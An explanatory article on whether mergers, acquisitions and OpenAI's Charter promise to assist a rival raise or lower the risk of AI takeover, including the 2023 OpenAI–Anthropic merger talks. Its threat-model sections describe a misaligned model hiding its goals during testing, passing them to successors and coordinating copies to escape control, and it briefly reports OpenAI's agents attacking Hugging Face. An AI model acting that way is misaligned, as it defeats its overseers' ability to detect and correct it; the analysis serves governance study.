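# Mergers and promises to assist a rival among frontier AI developers, and the risk of AI takeover

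## Why the number of AI developers could matter for a takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which people lose control of their future to AI systems. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and researchers disagree about whether having fewer of them would make the world safer. Some think it would make a takeover less likely, because companies in a race cut corners on safety. Others think a merger would make a takeover more likely, because it would put more computing power behind one system and leave fewer rivals able to stop that system if its goals turned out to be wrong.

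A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked their best models first, second and third, in that order, on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The Anthropic and OpenAI models also top a separate index at the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Meta and xAI joined the three main developers and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing a White House accord on AI safety in September, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Chinese makers of the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models trail further behind.

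It is unclear which companies belong in this group. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a "frontier" safety framework in 2025. The US government applies the term to models instead of companies. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities that would identify "covered frontier models". The definition matters because a fall from three developers to two is a much larger change than a fall from twelve to eleven. Rankings also change quickly. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Google's best model at 50 points, eight behind the leader. Three weeks later, a newer Google model scored 60, ahead of the October leader.

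### Two routes to a takeover

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers shape a model's behaviour through training and do not write its goals out as code, and they may not notice when it does. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

To take over alone, such a system would need a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, the book defines this as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The book pairs it with the idea of a singleton, a single global agency strong enough to solve every major coordination problem. Bostrom had coined that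 word earlier, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton or decline to, and Bostrom thinks an AI system would be more likely than a human group to use it.

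In a single-system takeover, one misaligned system, with its copies, gains a decisive strategic advantage. This could happen if a developer lets its model run most of its research, and the model hides its goals during testing, trains successors that share them, and pulls far ahead of every rival's systems before anyone sees the problem. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work). It says the project might then be able to raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep others from catching up. The note assumes that the AI obeys its owners, but a misaligned system in the same position would have the same means without being under anyone's control.

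A many-system takeover does not require such a lead. In this kind of takeover, humans lose control through the conflict, collusion or combined effect of several AI systems, none of which rules alone. Suppose banks, suppliers and armies hand their decisions to systems from different developers because organisations that wait for human approval lose to those that don't. The systems interact faster than people can follow, and after some years no government can switch them off without wrecking its own economy. Forecasters have written detailed scenarios of both kinds of takeover.

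The single-system route depends heavily on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. According to Grace's summary, a faster takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it) widens this lead, and the spread of ideas narrows it. Leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead. Even a short lead could be enough if progress accelerates steeply, because a project that starts just behind might still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

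The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest passage in the same post, doubts that this would happen, because new technologies usually spread and a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have grown since that 2014 estimate, and Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, put AI companies' yearly spending on chips and data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the necessary jump shrinks in proportion to the growth in budget, a developer that spends $100 billion needs a 100-fold jump, and a merger of two such developers needs a 50-fold one. On this assumption, the growth of budgets has reduced the necessary jump far more than one merger would.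 A merger can still matter if it removes the nearest competitor and so widens the leader's gap over its remaining rivals.

### What moves when developers consolidate

Consolidation here means any change that leaves fewer independent frontier developers. It takes several legal forms, which differ in whether they transfer compute, model weights or decision rights. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Decision rights are the authority to choose what to train, when to release it and when to stop.

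| Form | Compute | Staff | Model weights | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Moves to the joint company | Moves, apart from those who resign | Both sets move to the joint company | Move to one board, on which both sides may sit |
| Acquisition | Moves to the buyer | Moves, apart from those who resign | Move to the buyer | Move to the buyer |
| Exit | Returns to the market | Scatters, partly to rivals | May stay in storage, go to a buyer or become public | Lapse, unless a buyer takes over the business |
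| Assistance to a rival | Moves only if the helper lends or leases it | May work on the rival's project | Move only if the helper shares them | Stay with the rival for its own project |
| State-ordered pooling | Moves to the state's project | Moves if people agree to serve | Move if the order covers them | Move to the government or a body it appoints |

Real deals can mix these forms. For example, a company can buy a rival but let it run as a separate unit, which transfers decision rights and little else. Assistance is the loosest form. Its best-known example is OpenAI's promise in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI. Such a promise leaves open how much the helper hands over. Sending only safety researchers would make the rival more careful but perhaps not much faster, whereas giving it compute would mostly make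 it faster.

When a developer exits, its staff and chips can still go to its competitors. If most of them go to the leading developer, the leader gets much of what it would have gained from an acquisition, without having to absorb the rival's board or commitments.

State-ordered pooling differs from the other forms because the companies may not consent. Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world power in its own right, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take control once the danger is clear. In the same note, Forethought expects that such a seizure would produce a government project set up in haste and without other countries. It also observes that the project's governing board would, by default, have ultimate authority over what the AI does. Grace's summary similarly distinguishes the people who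 work on a project from those who control it. A merger can double the number of people working on a project while reducing the number of boards in control from two to one.

Developers can also coordinate without reducing their number, by agreeing to a limit on development that binds all of them.

### Four effects of losing a developer

The usual argument for consolidation is that it would reduce racing. A developer races when it works faster, or does less safety work, than it would if it had no rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the effort to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation, and they count loss of control to AI among the results. They are writing about the United States and China, but companies face a similar pressure, since a company that pauses for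 another month of tests may lose the lead to a rival. Bostrom's 2005 note lists avoiding arms races first among the benefits of a singleton. That benefit comes from having no rivals left. Going from three developers to two would not achieve it, and neither would merging every American developer if Chinese projects were close enough to worry the merged company.

Consolidation also means fewer chances for somebody to build a dangerous system. Each developer trains its own models, with its own methods and safety rules, and one bad failure at any of them might be enough for a takeover. Having one fewer developer removes that developer's chance of failing. How much this reduces the risk depends on which developer leaves, since losing the most careful of three removes little danger and lowers the average level of care. It also depends on what happens to the resources. A merged company with twice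 the compute could train a more capable system sooner than either partner would have alone, and a failure in that system could do more harm.

But having fewer developers also means losing independent systems that could check a bad one. Bostrom concedes that a singleton has the same weakness: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. Nothing outside a singleton could do this. Similarly, a rival AI developer's systems could detect an intrusion and defend networks against it, and the rival could hire engineers who quit in alarm. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately preserve diversity within itself. A merged developer could likewise keep two teams that train separate models and audit each other, although the board that set up the arrangement could also end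 it.

How much protection rivals provide is debatable. Developers that share methods, data and pressures may build systems that go wrong together (correlated failure), and a rival's system with the same flaw would offer little protection. Rivals are also not the only check, since governments can act as one too, as Forethought points out.

Finally, having fewer developers can mean a longer lead for the one in front. Suppose the second developer is three months behind the first and the third is a year behind. If the first two merge, the joint company leads by at least a year. If the second and third merge instead, the lead stays at three months, and may shrink as they pool their compute. Both mergers leave the same number of developers, but only the first lengthens the lead. A long lead lets the leader slow down for months to do safety work and still be ahead, but during those same months no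 outside system could match a misaligned system inside the company.

### Developers, models and copies

Arguments about concentration often conflate the number of developers, models and copies. Developers are organisations that decide separately what to train and release. Models are distinct sets of weights. Copies are instances running at the same time, and millions can run from a single set of weights.

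The numbers of leading developers, models and running copies can differ widely. In late October, two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, held the top five places in Artificial Analysis's index, which combines nine tests. But six models from five developers each led at least one of those tests. The number of copies could be far larger. Li and Bye estimated from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, that the hardware built over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

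A merger between two developers immediately reduces the number of developers by one. The number of different models and the number of running copies stay the same at first, because both families of models are still running on the same chips. The number of models falls later if the merged company drops one family to save money. Customers of both former companies then run copies of the same weights, so a hidden flaw in those weights reaches all of them. The total number of copies may hardly change, because it depends mainly on the supply of chips.

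Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people, as well as more powerful. Yet Grace notes that a model's copies could together outperform all of humanity without giving the model a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control the copies and use them for different ends. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. Her point holds as long as the copies do what those parties want. Copies of a misaligned model might share a goal that none of those parties chose. If they could also recognise one another and coordinate, ten million copies spread over a thousand customers could act as one party.

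## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing and help a rival if it was losing the race. Companies usually merge, sell themselves or help a competitor when a deal suits them at the time, but OpenAI made this commitment years in advance. It first published the Charter, a page of principles, in April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, and it set up a commercial arm the following year.

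"Stop-and-assist" is a more accurate name for the promise than "merge-and-assist", which some writers use, because its text does not mention a merger. The promise is separate from the "AGI clause" in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once AGI existed. Willison concluded that the clause ended in April 2026.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

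OpenAI begins the clause with a worry that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Because the worry is only about the late stage, OpenAI can compete as hard as it likes until then. Elsewhere in the Charter it commits itself to competing, on the grounds that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. The company therefore has to spend years getting to the front and then be willing to stop competing when that position is most valuable.

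The rival must be a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", but OpenAI defines neither term. "Value-aligned" presumably means that the project also wants AGI to benefit everyone, which would exclude almost no one. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say in their stated missions that they work for the benefit of humanity (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*).

Outsiders can roughly measure whether a company is "safety-conscious". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. A rival doesn't have to be safer than OpenAI to qualify, because the clause doesn't compare the two.

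The rival must also come "close to building AGI before we do", and OpenAI counts only "highly autonomous systems" as AGI. This condition could mean that the rival comes close while OpenAI is still some way off, or that the rival is on course to finish first, even if OpenAI is close behind. On the first reading, OpenAI could keep racing if both companies came close at the same time, which is when a race would be most dangerous. On the second, the promise would cover that case, but OpenAI would have to admit that it expected to lose.

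OpenAI says a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which leaves the company free to wait for stronger evidence or act on weaker evidence. Two years is also a long time compared with the gaps between leading models, which can close within weeks. Several developers, possibly including OpenAI, could easily pass the 50% mark at the same time. The forecast may also depend on OpenAI's own decision, since a rival with a 40% chance alone might have a 60% chance with OpenAI's help.

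OpenAI leaves everything else to "case-by-case agreements", which a rival might refuse to sign. The rival may not want a competitor's staff to see its methods, or its lawyers may worry about antitrust law, which restricts deals in which one company agrees to stop competing with another.

The Charter doesn't say who judges whether these conditions are met, so by default OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to AGI. It also doesn't say what OpenAI should do if two rivals qualify, and its wording ("this project") assumes that only one will. If one rival had a 70% chance of building AGI and an average safety record, and another had a 55% chance and an excellent record, helping the first would probably end the race sooner. Helping the second would favour the more careful company but might bring the two level and make them race harder. OpenAI could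 share its safety research with both, but any chips it gave to one would be unavailable to the other.

On the public evidence, Anthropic may already be close to qualifying. It has the best safety grades from outside groups, and Artificial Analysis ranked its top model above OpenAI's in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a 2026 interview that OpenAI would reach what he regards as AGI, at least internally, before 2027. If he is right, a rival at a similar level probably has a better-than-even chance of reaching it within two years. But OpenAI can answer that no rival will get there "before we do". Its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *The Work Now Within Reach* in September.

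### Whether the promise still stands

In April 2026, OpenAI appeared to have dropped the promise. That month, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared them with the 2018 Charter and reported that the new document had "no mention of stepping aside". In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work.

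The report was right about the new document, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. Altman does not mention the Charter in his essay or say that the principles replace it, although he promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. The Charter page still carried the clause on 16 August 2026, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) also found it there in September.

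The closest passage in Altman's essay is much weaker than the clause. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that while still competing. He does not say what would trigger such a period or that anyone would stop for good. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also told the Council in September that OpenAI would slow down.

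OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep the Charter online. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding document. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the corporation to publish the Charter, which the two parties describe as the principles it "will use to execute the Mission".

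How much this binds the company is debatable. On a narrow reading, OpenAI only has to keep a web page online. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues for a broader reading, in which OpenAI recommitted itself to the clause by adopting the Charter. It cites an attorney in the Delaware office, who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it acknowledges that the clause would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

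The memorandum also does not clearly stop OpenAI from rewriting the Charter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control or a new mission, but edits to the Charter are not on the list. (The list mentions a "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the certificate of incorporation.) OpenAI could delete the clause, publish what remains and argue that it had kept its word. California could reply that it had agreed to the Charter as it stood in 2025. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

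California's Attorney General has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation over a cyberattack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out in July 2026 against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so it does not test the Charter.

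Another term of the memorandum may matter more to the clause than the duty to publish it. On "safety and security issues", the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not what stockholders stand to gain or lose. If stopping to help a rival counts as such an issue, the directors could not refuse on the grounds that it would be expensive, though they could if it counts as ordinary business strategy. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

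The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has real but narrower power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. The company did not resist. However, the power spelled out in the memorandum is to halt the release of models, and a company can keep training a model that it does not release. The trial testimony that the campaigners quote concerns this kind of oversight, not the promise to assist a rival.

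The campaigners have twice asked OpenAI how it would carry out the promise. In November 2025 they asked it to immediately publish any plans it had. In September 2026 they asked it to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the clause, and to describe its preparations there. The memorandum requires such a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October. OpenAI appears not to have published it by early December, and has not otherwise explained how it would keep the promise.

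### Four ways to keep the promise

The simplest way for OpenAI to stop competing would be to halt training. It could do this without anyone's agreement, and could keep selling its existing models, since the Charter does not define "competing". A halt would also be easy to reverse if the rival turned out to be careless, because OpenAI would still have its staff and chips. But this makes the promise less reassuring to the rival, which has to plan for the possibility that OpenAI will resume training.

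OpenAI could also lend the rival its safety staff. They would bring experience of failures that the rival may not have seen, and they could raise the alarm if the rival cut corners. Even this help might speed up the rival if unfinished safety work had been delaying its next model.

A third way to assist is to hand over compute or model weights. OpenAI may not be able to transfer compute on its own, because it depends on cloud companies. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner under an amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April. Weights are easier to send, since OpenAI can copy them and keep the original. The rival could use OpenAI's model to check its own, which would improve safety if the two models had different flaws. The rival could also use OpenAI's model to write code and train successors, and any hidden goal in that model might then spread into the rival's systems.

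The last way is a full merger, which OpenAI's board discussed with Anthropic in 2023. A merger would put both companies under one board and would be very hard to undo. Outsiders would also have the most control over this option. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit must approve in writing any sale of material assets, and must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. The state may hire experts to examine the deal at the nonprofit's expense. None of these checks would apply to a halt in training.

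### An example with three equal developers

A simple example shows how much these choices matter. Developers A, B and C each have one unit of compute and are 24 months from AGI at their current speed. A made the promise, and B is the rival it wants to help. Assume for now that doubling a developer's compute doubles its speed.

| What A does | Compute of B and C | Months until B reaches AGI | Months until C reaches AGI | Who leads |
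|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps competing | 1 and 1 | 24 | 24 | A, B and C are level |
| Halts and keeps its chips out of the race | 1 and 1 | 24 | 24 | B and C are level |
| Halts, and C rents its chips | 1 and 2 | 24 | 12 | C, by 12 months |
| Gives its compute to B, or merges with B | 2 and 1 | 12 | 24 | B, by 12 months |

If A stops competing without assisting a rival, two equal developers remain and neither gains a lead, but B is under less pressure. Suppose each competitor independently has a 10% chance of overtaking B during a month in which B pauses for tests. The chance that at least one overtakes B is 19% with two competitors and 10% with one. A's exit therefore roughly halves the risk that B is overtaken during the pause, though B still has a reason to hurry.

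The result depends on what happens to A's chips. If A gives up its leases and C takes them over, C has twice the compute of B, so A's withdrawal has helped the developer it did not choose. To avoid this, A would have to keep paying for the chips or make sure they went to customers outside the race.

If A gives B its compute, B has twice as much as C and gains a 12-month lead. B could spend that year on safety work and still reach AGI at the same time as C. This is the best argument for a transfer, because otherwise B cannot pause without falling behind. But if B does not pause, AGI arrives in one year instead of two, and everyone has half as long to prepare. A transfer therefore makes most sense if B is required to spend the extra time on safety. A could also keep control of its chips and use them only to test B's models, so that B could do more safety work without training any faster.

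Extra compute probably brings diminishing returns. If speed grows only with the square root of compute, B would need about 17 months and lead by seven. But B would probably not start level with C, because the clause applies only to a rival that is already close. If B had 18 months to go while C had 24, doubling B's speed would cut its time to nine months and increase its lead from six months to 15.

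Transferring A's compute to B could increase the risk of takeover in one way, because B would then control two-thirds of the three developers' compute. If B's system had a hidden goal and tried to gain power, C would have only half as much compute as B to detect the attempt and defend against it. If A only halted, C would have as much compute as B. But C could also still build a dangerous system of its own, and B would have no compute advantage to help stop it.

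### Would the promise make a takeover less likely?

The clause could help long before anyone invokes it. A rival that is two months ahead of OpenAI but wants four more months of tests would expect to lose its lead by finishing them if it thought OpenAI would keep going. Being sure that OpenAI would stop would let it finish the tests. Rivals would also have a reason to become more careful, since only careful ones qualify for help. And coming second would be less bad for OpenAI, which says in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed.

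The promise can work only if the rival believes it, which is hard while OpenAI judges whether each condition has been met. A company that has spent years and a great deal of money trying to win will easily persuade itself that a competitor is less careful than it seems, or further behind. Outside assessors could help. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes how the company let four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. At present they can judge only how safe OpenAI is. If rivals gave them the same access, they could compare companies, and OpenAI could agree in advance to accept their judgement, though it has not offered to do so.

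The financial incentive to keep competing is a harder problem. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and people who buy them will not want it to stop competing. The nonprofit would also lose heavily if it did. After the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and by September 2026 its stake was worth nearly $200 billion. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

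The nonprofit is also not very independent of the corporation. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the memorandum, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI researcher who doubted in 2014 that a single project could outpace the rest of the world, joined in September 2026. Holders of two-thirds of the corporation's shares can also remove up to a third of its directors in any 12-month period.

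The rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety questions might reduce the conflict, if it covers this decision. OpenAI could also ask for shares in the rival in exchange for its compute, which investors who expected OpenAI to come second might prefer to continuing to compete. A plain halt would give them nothing comparable, so financial pressure pushes OpenAI towards a transfer or a merger, the options that give one system the biggest lead.

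OpenAI could decide now who would make the decision to stop competing and assist a rival, what evidence they would need and whether the help would include compute. It could also ask regulators which kinds of agreement they would allow. OpenAI can reasonably say that it cannot settle the other details until it knows which rival it would be helping, and a two-year trigger would leave some time to negotiate them if OpenAI noticed in time that a rival had reached it. But without any preparation, OpenAI would have to start from nothing when delay was most dangerous. Rivals also have little reason to rely on the promise in their own plans, because OpenAI does not seem to have prepared to carry it out.

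The objection most relevant to takeover is that the clause could make things worse even if it works as intended. A sincere and careful rival could still fail to notice that its system is misaligned. By helping, OpenAI would give that system more compute and would stop being one of the few organisations able to challenge it. The promise also fits badly with OpenAI's other commitments. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman argues that spreading power widely is much better than leaving superintelligence to "a small handful of companies".

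A defender of the clause can answer that it does not require OpenAI to transfer compute. OpenAI could halt, lend its safety staff, and keep its chips and models ready to restart or to help defend against a rival's system that went wrong. This seems the safest of the four versions if B is the only serious rival. It is less attractive if C is both close and reckless, because B might then need the extra compute to stay ahead. The clause does not distinguish between these situations, and it leaves the choice to an agreement that nobody has drafted.

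The promise would reduce competitive pressure more if several developers made it. In the example, B still faces pressure from C after A exits, and a matching promise from C would remove that pressure too. But if the first careful developer to come close to AGI could count on everyone else's compute, each developer would have a strong reason to race to that point.

OpenAI nevertheless appears to be the only frontier developer to have made such a promise. The mission statements that Lévesque quotes from Google DeepMind and Anthropic contain no similar promise. In its public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) measures its progress against five goals, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law, but not helping a competitor reach AGI first.

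## The OpenAI–Anthropic merger proposed in 2023, and the acquisitions since

OpenAI has never carried out its promise to stop competing and assist a rival, but its board discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023. The directors had just fired Sam Altman and needed a new chief executive. The talks ended within days, and the people involved still disagree about who started them and who wanted the deal.

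### What happened in November 2023

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November. Four directors remained: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their main concerns were Altman's honesty and management. Sutskever had written the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. McCauley later testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (Bay City News, 2026).

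Safety seems to have played a smaller part. McCauley questioned whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. In a paper that autumn, Toner and her co-authors had judged Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she claimed Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board.

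Sutskever gave the fullest account of the merger talks under oath in October 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call on the Saturday after the firing, or possibly the Sunday. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei. Sutskever described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical problems. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, though the only reason he gave was that he did not want the merger. He confirmed the meeting at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

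Press reports from 2023 describe the offer differently. The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, which relied on one person with direct knowledge, reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Sutskever spoke of Anthropic reaching out with a proposal, but he also said he did not know which side had contacted the other. Both accounts could be true if the board called first and Anthropic replied with terms, but nobody has confirmed this.

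The directors also disagree about who supported the merger. Sutskever testified that the others were "a lot more supportive" than he was and that Toner seemed the most supportive, although he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it. Toner denied this online, writing that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that he was wrong to recall other directors supporting a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* reports that she said at the trial that she had thought Amodei as chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Her statements are consistent, because a director could want Amodei to run OpenAI without wanting to combine the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, finds her correction highly credible.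 She knows what she did, and Sutskever's memory was vague. D'Angelo's and McCauley's views are less clear.

The reason the talks ended is also uncertain. Sutskever said that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, but he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that the two companies' agreements with investors got in the way. This is plausible, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Microsoft's competitors Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but Sutskever did not say so. The Information reported that Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023) cited two people who said that he also declined the merger.

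Events soon made the merger idea moot. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, the board approached at least three other executives about the job. On Sunday it made one of them, Emmett Shear, interim chief executive. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees were threatening to quit, and Altman had agreed to join Microsoft. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which the executives considered contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. He thought this could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Altman returned later that week.

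These accounts describe a search for a new leader, and none presents the merger as a way to slow the race. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival also fit the situation poorly, because it applies when a rival is close to building AGI first, and in November 2023 OpenAI had the leading model, GPT-4.

### What the merger would have changed

The merger would have turned two frontier developers into one only if OpenAI's staff had accepted it. They were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft even without a merger, and putting a competitor's chief executive in charge would probably not have calmed them. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there might have been able to continue much of their work.

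| Outcome | Where most OpenAI staff work | Independent developers that result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns, as he did | OpenAI | Two: OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Merger, and the staff stay | The merged company | One |
| Merger, and the staff follow Altman | Microsoft | Two: the merged company and Microsoft |
| No merger, and the staff follow Altman | Microsoft | Two or three: Anthropic, Microsoft and perhaps what is left of OpenAI |

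If the staff had followed Altman, the merger would not have reduced the number of developers. The merged company would have had OpenAI's model weights and Anthropic's researchers, while Microsoft would have had the data centres that ran GPT-4 and most of the people who built it. The two would have had strong reasons to race each other. The merged company would also have depended on Microsoft for computing power, at least until it could move its models elsewhere.

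Even with the staff on board, the merged company might have struggled to pool its compute. OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic's backers Google and Amazon run competing ones. Google was also developing its own frontier models. Each backer would have had to decide whether to keep supplying chips to a company in which its competitors held a stake. Competition authorities might also have objected. So the simple assumption that a merger doubles the compute behind one system may not have held here, at least at first.

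The merger could have made a larger difference to safety staff. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over how to develop and govern AI safely, and the merger would have put them in charge of it under Amodei. OpenAI instead kept Altman and replaced two of its independent directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that she worried the new directors had less experience with safety. Bay City News reported that by the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. A merged company under Amodei might have kept both teams.

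But the separation also gave unhappy staff somewhere to go. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Had the companies merged and the new management later neglected safety, he would not have had that option. Some of the people a merger would have brought together therefore ended up at the same company anyway, but OpenAI lost them.

The merger would not have ended the race either. Google released Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, in December 2023. A month earlier, Musk's new company, xAI, had announced its first Grok model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its first models. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models for others to build on. Most of these developers were behind OpenAI, but a merged company that paused for a year could not have expected them to wait.

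The merger might still have slowed everyone down a little. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If that is right, a merged company would have released models later, and Google would have had less reason to hurry. But this is a journalistic judgement that nobody can test, and it depends on Altman not starting a new rivalry from Microsoft.

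The models of 2023 were too weak to take over, so the merger would have affected takeover risk mainly by changing the later structure of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI now make the two highest-ranked models. If they had merged and still progressed as quickly, one company would own both, and Google would be its nearest rival. Gaps between the leading models can close within weeks, so the merged company's lead over Google would probably be short, at least among released models. But one fewer organisation would be able to examine or resist a dangerous frontier system.

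### Deals that went ahead

Several other AI companies have merged or been acquired, but none of the main deals joined two independent leaders, as the OpenAI–Anthropic merger would have. The closest precedent is Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014. Google already had its own AI research team, Google Brain, and the deal removed an independent developer. DeepMind kept its name and its leaders, but Google gained the final say over its work. DeepMind stayed in the race, with far more money and computing power than before.

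The purchase also helped create a competitor. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to reach AGI first. Within two years of the purchase, the number of independent developers was back to its earlier level. This weakens the argument that buying a rival reduces racing, because a deal that puts one company far ahead can persuade other people to start a new one.

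In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. No independent developer disappeared, because Google already owned both, but the number of separate model families fell. Brain had trained the large language model PaLM, and DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla. The combined team built a single family, Gemini, so Google may have lost some protection against hidden flaws. Google merged the teams to go faster, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combination would significantly accelerate its progress in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, so competition had encouraged the merger.

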